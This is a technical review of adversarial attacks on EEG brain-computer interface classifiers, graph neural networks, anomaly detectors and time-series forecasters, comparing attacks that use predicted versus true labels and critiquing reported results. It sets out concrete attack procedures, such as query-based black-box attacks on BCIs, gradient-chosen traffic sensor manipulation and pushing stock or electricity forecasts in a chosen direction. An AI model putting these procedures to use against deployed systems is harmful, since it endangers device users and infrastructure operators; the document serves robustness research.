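An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In a brain-computer interface, a classifier turns these recordings into commands for a device such as a wheelchair. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, were the first to attack these classifiers. Their method, unsupervised FGSM, takes the ordinary sign step but uses the predicted class in the loss instead of the true class. The attacker inserts a program between the preprocessing of the signal and the classifier.

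The experiments used three datasets. In P300, the classifier has to detect the brain's response to seeing an image the person is looking for. In ERN, it has to detect the response to feedback that something went wrong. The four classes in MI are imagined movements of the left hand, right hand, feet and tongue. The perturbation limit ε was 0.1 for P300 and ERN and 0.05 for MI, on signals scaled to similar standard deviations. The attacked classifiers were three convolutional networks: EEGNet, which has only about 1,000 parameters, and the larger DeepCNN and ShallowCNN.

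The table gives their results for people whose recordings the network had not trained on. The figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy of each class, because P300 has far more recordings without the response than with it. The grey-box attacker has the target's training data but not its design or parameters, so it trains a surrogate model and uses that model's gradient and predicted class. The last column gives the results for surrogates of the two other designs.

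| Dataset and target | No attack (%) | Random noise (%) | If every prediction flipped (%) | White-box (%) | Grey-box, same design (%) | Grey-box, other designs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P300, EEGNet | 63.1 | 63.0 | 36.9 | 37.9 | 40.9 | 47.3 / 53.1 |
| P300, DeepCNN | 63.7 | 63.5 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 41.2 | 45.0 / 48.8 |
| P300, ShallowCNN | 62.3 | 62.3 | 37.7 | 37.8 | 40.1 | 48.0 / 46.9 |
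| ERN, EEGNet | 62.7 | 63.1 | 37.3 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 35.3 / 54.6 |
| ERN, DeepCNN | 64.0 | 64.3 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 39.0 / 51.9 |
| ERN, ShallowCNN | 63.9 | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 37.0 | 55.3 / 51.3 |
| MI, EEGNet | 45.0 | 44.6 | – | 23.7 | 25.3 | 28.3 / 27.9 |
| MI, DeepCNN | 47.0 | 46.6 | – | 25.5 | 28.7 | 35.4 / 29.5 |
| MI, ShallowCNN | 47.3 | 46.6 | – | 26.1 | 26.6 | 35.2 / 30.1 |

Random noise of the same size changed accuracy by less than a point, so the drop in accuracy comes from the gradient. On the two-class datasets, the white-box accuracies are all within a point of what flipping every prediction would give, so the attack had almost no room left to improve. Accuracy stayed at 36% to 38% because of the labels.

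Zhang and Wu report no results for FGSM with true labels, but Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, used true labels to attack the same three networks on ERN and MI, both with ε = 0.1. Almost all the altered recordings fooled the classifiers, which would put accuracy near zero. The two studies are not a controlled comparison, but the difference on ERN is about what we would expect from the arithmetic.

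When a model is very accurate, its predictions serve an attacker nearly as well as the true classes. Zhang and Wu also trained EEGNet on averages of ten P300 recordings from the same person, which raised its balanced accuracy to 96.8%. The attack reduced it to 3.2%. Operators average recordings to make such systems more reliable, but the higher accuracy also gave the attacker better labels.

In two cases on ERN, a grey-box attacker did more damage than the white-box one, probably because the surrogate and the target make different mistakes. Where the target is wrong and the surrogate is right, the attack uses the surrogate's prediction, which is the true class, and leaves the target's mistake in place.

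Changing the input format did not protect the classifier either. Many MI systems first convert the signal into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. The conversion is differentiable, so Zhang and Wu computed the gradient through it back to the raw signal. Their attack reduced average accuracy from 73.8% to 20.7%.

### Learning the labels by asking the target

The black-box attacker of Zhang and Wu has neither the target's parameters nor its training data, but can buy the same system and watch how it responds. This attacker

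1. records a few people's brain signals and collects the target's answers to them,
2. trains a surrogate on those answers,
3. moves each recording by a step of 0.5 along the sign of the surrogate's gradient, asks the target to label the results, and retrains on the larger set,
4. repeats step 3 once more, then runs unsupervised FGSM on the surrogate.

The results depended heavily on the surrogate. EEGNet's balanced accuracy on ERN fell from 76.1% to 32.9% when the surrogate was another EEGNet, but only to 70.1% when it was a ShallowCNN. DeepCNN's balanced accuracy on MI fell from 51.9% to 43.5% at the lowest across the three surrogate designs.

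Step 3 doubles the number of questions each time. In *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jiang, Zhang and Wu (2019) tried to choose the questions better. They take two recordings with different answers, repeatedly halve the distance between them until they are close to the surrogate's decision boundary, and then move sideways along the boundary to a new point for the target to label. When the target and surrogate were both EEGNets, their method lowered balanced accuracy on P300 from 72.7% to 54.6%, compared with 61.6% for the older method with the same number of questions. The older method did better with DeepCNN as the target and the same surrogate design, reaching 66.8% compared with 70.5% for theirs.

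An attacker may not be able to query the classifier at all. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) studies a situation that large pretrained models have made common, where a developer publishes an EEG encoder and others privately build classifiers on top of it. The encoder turns a recording into a list of features but has no classes, so the attacker uses a small set of labelled recordings from the same task and averages the features of each class to form a prototype. The similarity between a new recording's features and each prototype serves as the score zₖ. The attacker then computes the gradient of the cross-entropy on these scores through the public encoder and takes one FGSM step.

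Averages of a few labelled recordings are unreliable because brain signals vary a lot between people and sessions. Cong and colleagues therefore reduce the influence of the feature directions that vary most within a class before making comparisons. Across three tasks and four encoders, their perturbations made the private classifiers misclassify recordings more effectively than attacks that only push the features away from their original values. However, their loss still uses the true class of the recording under attack. An attacker who doesn't know it could use the class of the nearest prototype, with the drawback already described.

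### Label leaking

Using true labels in the attack can also make a robustness test misleading. Consider a linear model with two classes and weights w. With true labels, FGSM adds ε · sign(w) to every input of one class and subtracts it from every input of the other, so the perturbation marks the correct class. A network trained on such examples can learn to recognise this mark, and may classify attacked inputs better than clean ones. Researchers call this label leaking. Using predicted labels prevents it, because the altered input then depends only on the original input and the model, so it can't carry information about the true class that the original lacked.

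*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026), an EEG study, reports suspicious results of this kind. It tested four networks under FGSM, with the true class in the formula. The paper's own small network was 88.2% accurate on clean data and 73.0% after an attack, which is plausible. But the paper also reports accuracies of 100.0%, 99.99% and 99.94% for ε = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and DeepConvNet went from 47.7% on clean data to 99.4% at ε = 0.1. Chowdhury and Hossain credit the spectrogram inputs, consistent training and the averaging of several models, none of which explains why an attack would improve accuracy. The paper lists adversarial training among its keywords and shows results for a "robust model", so label leaking is a likely but unestablished cause. Whatever the cause, the high figures are not evidence of robustness.

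They also perturb the spectrogram image rather than the brain signal, so an attacker would still have to find a signal that produces the altered image.

Label leaking can't explain a gain in accuracy on clean data. *SAFE* (2026), a paper on training brain-computer interfaces without pooling people's data, cites a method called ABAT that aligns EEG data, then trains on adversarial examples, and improves accuracy on both clean and attacked recordings.

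### Unlabelled nodes and the meta-gradient attack

In node classification, missing labels are part of the task. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) gave both the model and the attacker the labels of 10% of the nodes. The attacker tried to alter the graph so that a model trained on it would misclassify as many of the other 90% as possible.

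Metattack comes in two versions. Meta-Train raises the loss on the labelled nodes, on the assumption that a model that fits its training nodes badly will also do badly on other nodes. Meta-Self raises the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using a surrogate model's predictions in place of the true classes. The surrogate is the simplified GCN used in Nettack.

The attacker also has to predict how a change to the graph will affect training. Gradient descent updates the weights θ by

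θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇_θ J_train(θₜ, A)

so the final weights θ_T depend on the adjacency matrix A through every step. The gradient of the attacker's loss J therefore has two parts:

dJ/dA = ∂J/∂A + (∂J/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

The meta-gradient is the sum of two parts. The first holds the weights fixed, as FGSM does, and the second accounts for how the altered graph would have changed the weights. The attacker computes the meta-gradient by backpropagating through all 100 steps of training. The attack then flips the permitted pair with the largest value of (1 − 2A) times the meta-gradient, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats until the budget runs out.

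With 5% of the edges changed, a GCN trained on the altered graph misclassified the following shares of the unlabelled nodes:

| Attack | Classes used for unlabelled nodes | Cora-ML (%) | Citeseer (%) | Political blogs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | True | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Meta-Train | None | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | Predicted | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
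| Meta-gradient with true classes | True | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

Using predicted classes instead of true ones barely weakens the attack here. Zügner and Günnemann also tested two other models, and over the nine combinations of model and network, the true classes gave the stronger attack in five and the predicted ones in four. The limited budget partly explains this. An attack on a single recording can flip every prediction, including the wrong ones, but changing 5% of the edges can flip the predictions for only some of the nodes, so a wrong label hurts the attacker only if the attack uses edge changes on that node.

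The attack depends heavily on the second part of the gradient. On Cora-ML, a version that ignored this part raised the error only from 16.6% to 17.2%, a smaller increase than DICE's partly random flips caused. Another test, in which the attack changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges, showed that it does its damage by corrupting the training. Weights trained on the original graph were 85% accurate on that graph and still 83% accurate on the altered one. Weights trained on the altered graph were 40% accurate on it and only 52% accurate on the original.

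Backpropagating through 100 training steps takes a lot of memory, so Zügner and Günnemann also tried a version that uses less. It adds up the ordinary gradients from each training step and treats the weights as constants. This version raised the error on Cora-ML to 20.7% when it used both the known and the predicted labels. With the full meta-gradient, an attacker who could see only 30% of the nodes still raised the error to 21.2%, although the attacker changed 10% of the edges to do so.

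### Which nodes the loss spends the budget on

For a single input, the factor 1 − p_c has no effect on the sign step. In an attack on a whole graph, many nodes share a budget of a few edge flips, and the attack ranks the flips by gradient size, so the size of each node's gradient matters.

Cross-entropy is a poor measure of which changes will lower accuracy. Suppose the model gives the true class of one node a probability of 5%, so the node is already misclassified, and gives the true class of another node 55%. Lowering the first probability to 0.5% raises the loss by 2.3. Lowering the second to 45%, which makes the prediction wrong in a two-class task, raises the loss by only 0.2. An attack on the average cross-entropy therefore favors the first change, which doesn't affect accuracy. Geisler and colleagues, in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, saw this on the citation network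 PubMed, where an attack that could change 1% of the edges used much of that budget on nodes that were already misclassified. In some runs the loss kept rising while accuracy recovered.

They require a loss for this purpose to give no weight to misclassified nodes and, among the others, to favour those closest to the decision boundary. They prove that using the budget on nodes in the order such a loss ranks them is optimal if the nodes don't influence one another and the budget needed to change a node's predicted class depends only on its distance from the boundary.

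The Carlini-Wagner loss, which many attacks use, meets only the first requirement. It is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the true class, cut off at zero once the node is misclassified. Its slope is the same for every correctly classified node, so an attack may waste its budget on confident nodes without flipping any. Geisler and colleagues propose two alternatives. Masked cross-entropy averages the usual cross-entropy loss over only the nodes that the model still classifies correctly. The tanh margin applies tanh to the difference between the two scores, so the slope is steepest at the decision boundary and flattens on both sides.

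The paper compares the losses on a GCN for Cora-ML, with true labels and a budget of 10% of the edges. One attack, called FGSM in the paper, greedily flips the edges with the largest gradients, and the other is PGD on relaxed edges. The GCN was 82.7% accurate before the attacks.

| Loss | Accuracy after greedy flips (%) | Accuracy after PGD (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 73.6 | 72.0 |
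| Carlini-Wagner | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1 | 73.6 |
| Tanh margin | 65.3 | 66.2 |

Masking roughly doubled the damage from the greedy attack, from 9.1 to 18.6 points. With a budget of 1%, it raised the damage from 1.3 to 3.2 points.

Masking did not help PGD. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy gives it no gradient, so the values of the edges that caused the error stop increasing. But PGD still subtracts the same amount from every edge value after each step to stay within the budget. Those values then fall until the node is classified correctly again, and the process repeats. The tanh margin loss still has a gradient just past the decision boundary, which keeps the node misclassified.

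The best loss also depends on the target. When Geisler and colleagues applied the PGD flips to models with robust ways of averaging neighbours, plain cross-entropy did slightly more damage than the tanh margin. For one of these models, accuracy was 74.5% with cross-entropy and 75.8% with the margin. They had computed the flips on an undefended GCN, so the result measures transfer between models.

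All these figures assume an attacker who knows every true class. Masking needs this knowledge to identify the nodes the model gets wrong. If the attacker uses predicted classes instead, every node counts as correct at the start, so the mask only stops the attack from using more flips on nodes whose prediction has already changed. The nodes that were wrong from the beginning, about 17% on Cora-ML, stay in the loss, and some flips will correct them. A loss that favours nodes near the boundary may make this worse, since many mistakes are probably low-confidence predictions.

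With plain cross-entropy, one advantage of using predicted classes is that no node starts out badly misclassified relative to them, so the gradient is not initially concentrated on nodes that are already misclassified. This may be why Meta-Self beat the version with true classes on Cora-ML, although nobody has tested this explanation.

### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector flags unusual events in a series, such as the readings from a satellite. Most detectors train on mainly normal data and have no classes. One common type predicts the next readings, and another compresses recent readings and reconstructs them. The size of the prediction or reconstruction error is the anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

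The alarm itself has no useful gradient, so the attacker differentiates the error. For a detector f that predicts the readings y from a window x, a sign step that causes false alarms is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ‖f(x) − y‖²)

Subtracting the gradient-sign step lowers the error and can hide a real anomaly. An attacker can cause false alarms everywhere without knowing which stretches are anomalous. To make every classification wrong, the attacker has to choose the sign for each window, and can use the detector's own classification as the surrogate label, adding the step if the score is below the threshold and subtracting it if the score is above.

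For a detector that reconstructs its input, the target y is x itself, so the attacker always has it. But the attacker must compute the gradient through both copies of x, the input and the target. Suppose the detector takes a single value and returns 0.9 times that value. The score is (0.9x − x)² = 0.01x², so at x = 1 the attacker should increase x to raise the score. If the software holds the target fixed at 1, the gradient is 2 × 0.9 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.18, and the sign step decreases x instead.

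Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, ran FGSM and a 40-step PGD on three detectors, with ε = 0.1 on standardised data. One of the detectors, MTAD-GAT, uses graph attention to relate the sensors to one another, and both predicts and reconstructs their readings. They tested it on data from a Mars rover (MSL), a soil-moisture satellite (SMAP) and a group of servers (SMD), and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalies found and is 1 for a perfect detector. The black-box attacker does not have the detector's parameters and uses a simpler graph network as a surrogate.

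| Attack | MSL | SMAP | SMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.950 | 0.894 | 0.999 |
| FGSM, white-box / black-box | 0.719 / 0.751 | 0.804 / 0.847 | 0.803 / 0.852 |
| PGD, white-box / black-box | 0.687 / 0.727 | 0.775 / 0.815 | 0.665 / 0.749 |

Using the surrogate weakened the attacks only slightly, and PGD was stronger than FGSM throughout. But Tariq and colleagues don't report the effect of random noise of the same size alongside these results, so they don't show how much of the damage was due to the gradient.

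Their explanation of the results for MSCRED, a detector that reconstructs its input, contradicts the figures they report. The F1 score fell from 0.890 to 0.493 under FGSM, which they attribute to the detector flagging everything as an anomaly. Because anomalies make up about 1% of that dataset, such a detector would have 100% recall and about 1% precision. They report 50.0% recall and 48.7% precision, which would fit an average over the normal and anomalous classes for a detector that flagged almost nothing. The attack clearly broke the detector, but it is uncertain whether it made the detector flag everything or almost nothing.

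The results for the third detector, CLMPPCA, are easier to interpret because Tariq and colleagues report its prediction errors directly. The Korean Aerospace Research Institute was using it to monitor a satellite. Across the satellite's ten subsystems, FGSM multiplied the average error by 3 to 30, and PGD by 5 to 42. With a surrogate model, FGSM still multiplied it by 1.8 to 17. The error stayed above the threshold, so the detector could no longer separate anomalies from normal readings. CLMPPCA's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, which was then offline while they looked for a defence.

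## Attacking a forecast when the future is unknown

When FGSM attacks a forecaster, the y in its loss is the future values the model is trying to predict. Researchers who test a model on old data already have these values. According to Su and colleagues, Mode and Hoque used them to run FGSM and BIM on convolutional and recurrent forecasters. Such tests measure how badly a model can fail, but a real attacker couldn't use this method. *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, 2021) points out that at 11:30 no sensor has yet measured the traffic at 11:35.

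In an attack on a classifier, the predicted class is usually a good substitute for the true one. But if an attack on a forecaster substitutes the model's own forecast for the unknown future, FGSM with the usual loss leaves the input unchanged.

### Why the model's own forecast gives no gradient

Let fₕ(x) be the forecast for step h, and let ỹₕ be the value the attacker puts into the loss in place of the unknown yₕ. For an altered input x′, the squared error and its gradient are

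J = (1/H) Σₕ (fₕ(x′) − ỹₕ)²

∇J = (2/H) Σₕ (fₕ(x′) − ỹₕ) · ∇fₕ(x′)

If the surrogate label is the forecast for the original series, ỹₕ = fₕ(x), then at x′ = x every difference fₕ(x′) − ỹₕ is zero, and so is the gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original series. BIM also starts from the original series, so it stays there however many steps it takes. MI-FGSM fails because it divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, and both are zero. Switching to absolute error doesn't help, because that loss has a kink at zero, where software normally returns a gradient of 0.

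If the attacker uses the model's own forecast in place of the unknown future, the loss measures how far the forecast has moved, which is zero at the clean input. *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) states the general result that any smooth distance that is smallest at the clean input has zero gradient there. Using a classifier's predicted class as the label avoids this problem because the label treats the class as certain, while the classifier gives it slightly less than 100%. If the attacker used the classifier's full list of probabilities as the label, the gradient would again be zero.

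A tester who makes this mistake sees the same error before and after the attack, and may conclude that the model is robust.

### Random starts, noisy labels and second derivatives

PGD's random start avoids the problem because the forecast at x + u already differs a little from the forecast at x. Take a model with a single output, and let g be the gradient of that output. Near x, the gradient of the loss at the random start is approximately

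∇J ≈ 2(g · u) · g

The sign step is therefore ε · sign(g) if the random start raised the forecast and −ε · sign(g) if it lowered it. Later steps continue in the same direction.

Adding noise to the label has the same effect. The attack pushes the forecast away from the noisy label, so it pushes a forecast of 96 down if the label is 96.2 and up if the label is 95.8. For a single attack step and a single output, the size of the noise doesn't matter because the sign function discards it. When the forecast covers many time steps, independent noise on each of them pushes some up and others down, and these pushes partly cancel in the first attack step.

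Another remedy uses second derivatives. It comes from virtual adversarial training, a way to train classifiers on unlabelled examples by making their outputs change as little as possible under small perturbations. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how far apart two probability distributions are. The first derivative of this divergence is zero at the clean input, so the change caused by a small perturbation r is approximately

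D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The most damaging r of a given length lies along the direction in which D curves most, the leading eigenvector of H. The method finds it without ever writing H down:

1. Pick a random direction d and move a tiny distance along it.
2. Compute the gradient of D there, which is proportional to Hd.
3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d, repeating steps 1 and 2 if needed.
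4. Spend the whole budget along d.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that one round was enough for high performance on several benchmark datasets. The method also fits forecasting, because the 2015 paper allows a Gaussian distribution as the model's output. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ², the divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²), which is squared error up to a constant factor.

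Suppose a forecaster has two inputs and one output with gradient g = (2, −1). If the random starting direction d is (0.6, 0.8), then g · d = 0.4 and one round returns the direction of g. If d is (0.3, 0.9), then g · d = −0.3 and one round returns the direction of −g. The method finds the right line in one round, but the sign depends on the random start. Extra computation can't determine the sign, because rᵀHr is the same for r and −r.

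### Moving a forecast and raising its error

An attack can make a forecast more accurate if it pushes the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the model forecasts 96, the true value will be 100, and the attacker can shift the forecast by 3. Pushing it down to 93 raises the error from 4 to 7, but pushing it up to 99 lowers the error to 1.

An attacker who can't tell which side the truth is on might as well toss a coin. The result depends on how the shift compares with the error the model already makes:

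| Shift the attack causes | Error after pushing down | Error after pushing up | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 20 | 24 | 16 | 20 |

Averaged over the two directions an attacker could push the forecast, the error is the larger of the clean error and the shift. With a clean error of 4, a shift of 3 therefore gains the attacker nothing on average, while a shift of 20 greatly raises the error in either direction. Pushing the wrong way raises the error only if the shift is more than twice the clean error, here more than 8. An attacker who knows the true future can always raise the error by the full shift, so this knowledge matters most when the budget is small.

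Whether a shift in a random direction harms the forecast on average depends on the error measure. If the clean forecast is off by 4 and the attack shifts it by 3, up or down with equal chance, the error becomes 7 or 1. The average absolute error stays at 4, but the average squared error rises from 16 to 25.

A better surrogate label could in principle fall on the same side of the forecast as the true value. It doesn't have to be accurate. If the true value is 100, a label of 97 works just as well if both are above the forecast. But anyone who could reliably tell which side the true value is on could also use that knowledge to correct the forecast. Against a well-trained model, the attacker therefore needs information the model lacks, such as advance notice of a factory shutdown.

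### Choosing a direction or a target

Many attackers have no interest in the error as such. Someone who wants a utility to buy too much electricity wants a high forecast, whatever the true demand turns out to be. For this the loss needs no label. The attacker takes the sum of the forecast values and follows its gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Σₕ fₕ(x))

Subtracting the step pushes the forecast down. There is no zero-gradient problem because the loss doesn't measure distance from the clean forecast.

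Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, used a loss of this kind to change the trend of stock price forecasts. The target, a network called N-HiTS, read 100 days of prices and forecast the next 20. The attack computes the slope m of the line between the first and last forecast values, sets a direction t of +1 or −1, and takes repeated sign steps to lower the loss

J = c · e^(−tdm)

where c and d are positive constants. Their values barely matter. The gradient of J is a single number times the gradient of m, and the sign function discards the size of that number.

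Luszczynski tested the attacks on the first 300 days of 72 stocks, with each price allowed to change by at most 2% of the stock's median. The FGSM and BIM attacks in the comparison had the true prices in their loss:

| Attack | True future needed | Mean absolute error | Slope between end points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 2.15 | 0.0337 |
| FGSM | Yes | 2.57 | 0.0322 |
| BIM | Yes | 3.38 | 0.0348 |
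| Slope attack, up | No | 2.26 | 0.0676 |
| Slope attack, down | No | 2.23 | −0.0002 |

The slope attack doubled the trend or flattened it completely while hardly changing the error, whereas BIM raised the error by more than half and barely changed the average trend. A second version of the slope attack, which uses the slope of the best-fitting line through all the forecast values, raised that slope from 0.0222 to 0.0496 and the error to 2.49. The slope attacks would seem to have failed if judged by forecast error alone.

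A targeted attack measures the loss between the forecast and a chosen sequence t, then subtracts the sign step from the input to bring the forecast closer to t. The gradient is generally nonzero because the target differs from the clean forecast. But the attacker must build the target from something they know. In *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the target is y + 0.1|y|, where y is apparently the true future. *Fre-CW* attacks the transformer PatchTST and the linear model DLinear, with ε = 0.25 on standardised data. On PatchTST for ETTm1, a set of readings from an electricity transformer, the mean distance to the target was 0.358 before the attack, 0.264 after FGSM, 0.262 after PGD and 0.198 after the paper's own method, which optimises the perturbation directly and also compares the frequencies in the forecast and the target.

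These figures show that the attack can control the forecast, but not that it makes the forecast less accurate. In the earlier example, the true value is 100 and the target is 110. An attack that moves the forecast from 96 to 99 brings it closer to the target and also makes it more accurate. Feng and colleagues report only the distance to the target, so their results do not show whether the attacked forecasts were worse than the clean ones.

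### Traffic sensors joined in a graph

Traffic forecasting combines the two kinds of data this report covers, time series and graphs. Each road sensor is a node with a time series of speeds, edges link related sensors, and a graph network forecasts all the sensors together. Attackers can change the speed readings but not the roads, so the edges stay fixed and the perturbation is continuous.

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun first considered using the latest observed speed as the surrogate label, but judged it too inaccurate. Instead, they set the target to the lowest speed in the dataset if a road is currently fast, and to the highest if it is slow. The target is so distant that the attack pushes the forecast consistently in one direction, but whether that raises the error depends on how far the forecast moves.

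They also limited the attack to a single sensor. To find the weakest one, they compute a fixed perturbation, apply it to one sensor at a time and count how many sensors then have a forecast error above 5 km/h. The attacker can do this on old data, where the future is known. They use a genetic algorithm to avoid trying every sensor. With changes limited to 15 km/h, they report that accuracy drops by at least 15% and about 10% of the sensors are severely affected.

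Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, used a noisy surrogate label instead and attacked a tenth of the sensors. Their attack works as follows:

1. Estimate the latest readings from earlier ones, since the attacker may have to act before they arrive.
2. Run the forecaster and add random noise of up to ε/10 to its forecast. The result is the surrogate label.
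3. Run the iterated sign attack on all sensors, and rank the sensors by the size of their gradients, counting only the positive entries.
4. Take five sign steps of 0.1 on the top 10% of sensors, clipping each reading to within ε of its starting value.

The method uses the size of the gradient to choose which sensors to change and its sign to set the change to each reading. It therefore combines the selection rule used for edges in graph attacks with the sign step used for pixels in image attacks.

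The main test used PeMS-BAY, five months of speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. The forecaster, Graph WaveNet, read one hour of data and predicted the next. The table gives the mean absolute error for three levels of access:

| What the attacker lacks | Clean error | Error after attack | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, true future known | 2.03 | 6.47 | 3.2 |
| True future and latest readings | 1.975 | 6.13 | 3.1 |
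| The same, plus the model's parameters | 1.977 | 4.56 | 2.3 |

The paper's abstract reports damage of up to 67.8%, calculated as the rise in error divided by the error under attack. Dividing by the clean error, as is usual, gives a rise of about 210%.

Not knowing the future seems to have weakened the attack very little, although the comparison isn't exact because Liu, Liu and Jiang retrained the forecaster for the first row. The large perturbation budget explains much of this. They scaled speeds to between 0 and 1 and set ε to 0.5, so a chosen sensor could be wrong by half the full range. If speeds ran from 0 to 80, a reading of 60 could become 20. The attack without the true future moved the forecasts by 5.16 on average, far more than the clean error of 1.975, and shifts that large increase the error whether the forecasts move up or down.

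On METR-LA, a dataset of Los Angeles traffic speeds, the clean error was larger than the change the attack made to the forecasts, the reverse of the other dataset. The clean error was 6.35, and the two versions of the attack moved forecasts by only 2.65 and 2.88. They raised the error to 7.72 and 7.94, increases of 22% and 25%, which are much smaller than on the other dataset. Neither dataset has a control with random noise of the same size, so the tests don't separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of very large false readings.

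Choosing sensors by gradient helped much more on some networks than on others. The baselines in the next table choose sensors at random or by their position in the road network, and run PGD or a momentum attack. Each column gives the error of the strongest attack of its kind on PeMS-BAY:

| Forecaster | No attack | Best baseline | Sensors chosen by gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 5.53 | 6.13 |
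| STGCN | 2.83 | 9.61 | 10.26 |
| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.26 | 5.29 |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.77 | 16.03 |

On Graph WaveNet, the paper's own attack reached 5.90 even with randomly chosen sensors, so most of its damage came from the perturbation rather than the choice of sensors.

Liu, Liu and Jiang found that the attack did relatively less harm to longer forecasts, and suggest that the surrogate label gets worse as the forecast reaches further ahead. The error rose about fourfold for 5-minute forecasts, from 0.95 to 3.95, and threefold for 60-minute forecasts. But the absolute rise was larger at 60 minutes, 4.2 compared with 3.0, so the lower ratio may only reflect the higher clean error at 60 minutes.

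Training on the paper's own attacked examples protected the model well in the reported tests. Against PGD on randomly chosen sensors, it reduced the error from 6.15 to 2.47, and the error on clean data rose only from 2.03 to 2.09. The defence table leaves out the paper's strongest attack.

### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model trains on many series from different fields and then forecasts new ones without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather and births. Their untargeted attack uses the model's forecast for the unaltered series in place of the unknown future values.

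The paper runs PGD for 300 steps but doesn't state where it starts. The attack can't have started exactly at the original series, because the gradient there would have been zero and the attack changed the forecasts. It probably used PGD's usual random start.

PGD needs gradients, but two of the models, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, block them by turning values into discrete categories. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used SimBA, which only needs to query the model. SimBA adds a small pattern to the series, keeps it if the forecast moves further from the label, and otherwise tries subtracting it. The zero gradient is not a problem because SimBA compares losses, and any change in the forecast raises the loss above zero.

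A third attack, ZOO, estimates the gradient from pairs of queries on either side of the current value. At the clean series the two losses are almost equal, so their difference is close to zero and ZOO has the same problem. It was the weakest of the three attacks, although its limit of 500 queries may be enough to explain that.

The score is the rise in error divided by the clean error, so 1 means that the error doubled. The table gives the average over the eight datasets, with the range in brackets:

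| Model | PGD | SimBA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM | 33.1 (14.6 to 48.8) | 2.2 (1.0 to 4.0) |
| Moirai | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.7) |
| UniTS | 0.5 (0.1 to 1.5) | 0.1 (0.0 to 0.2) |
| TimeMoE | 0.3 (0.0 to 0.8) | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.6) |
| Chronos | – | 0.4 (0.1 to 1.1) |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 1.4 (0.5 to 2.5) |

PGD multiplied TimesFM's error by up to 50. TimeMoE looks robust to PGD, but SimBA, which searches by trial and error, did more harm to it on all eight datasets. An attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as SimBA, so PGD was probably getting poor gradients. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is the model's gating, which sends each input to a few of many sub-networks. UniTS held up against both attacks, which they attribute to its training on several tasks at once.

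They warn against reading the scores as a ranking, because the surrogate label is the model's own forecast and dividing by the clean error favours models that were inaccurate to begin with. On the weather data under SimBA, Moirai scores 0.13 and Chronos 0.19, which makes Moirai look more robust. But Moirai's clean error is 0.21 and Chronos's is 0.05, so their errors after the attack are roughly 0.24 and 0.06, and Moirai's error rose by more in absolute terms.

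The perturbation budget is another reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues set the largest change per value to ε times the variance of the input, with ε from 0.25 to 1. The size of this budget relative to the standard deviation therefore depends on the unit of measurement. With ε = 1, each value in a series with a standard deviation of 0.5 may change by 0.25, or half a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10, each value may change by 100, or ten standard deviations. Unless they standardised the data first, some perturbations were very large.

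Forecasts were most sensitive to the last readings in the input window, so attacks that alter only part of the window target those. Lengthening the window from 128 to 512 values improved clean accuracy, but it raised the error more than sevenfold when PGD altered half the window. Larger versions of a model were usually easier to attack with gradients, except for TimesFM.

Zhang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, with targets that need no knowledge of the future. Each target is a transformed version of the clean forecast:

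tₕ = a · fₕ(x) + c(h)

A negative a turns the forecast upside down, and other values of a stretch or shrink it. The term c(h) adds a steady drift or shifts only some of the steps. The table shows how much of the distance between forecast and target PGD closed, so 1 is a perfect hit and a negative number means that the forecast ended further from the target than it began:

| Target | TimesFM | TimeMoE | UniTS | Moirai |
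| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upside down (a = −1) | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Half as large | 0.70 | −0.13 | −0.76 | 0.60 |
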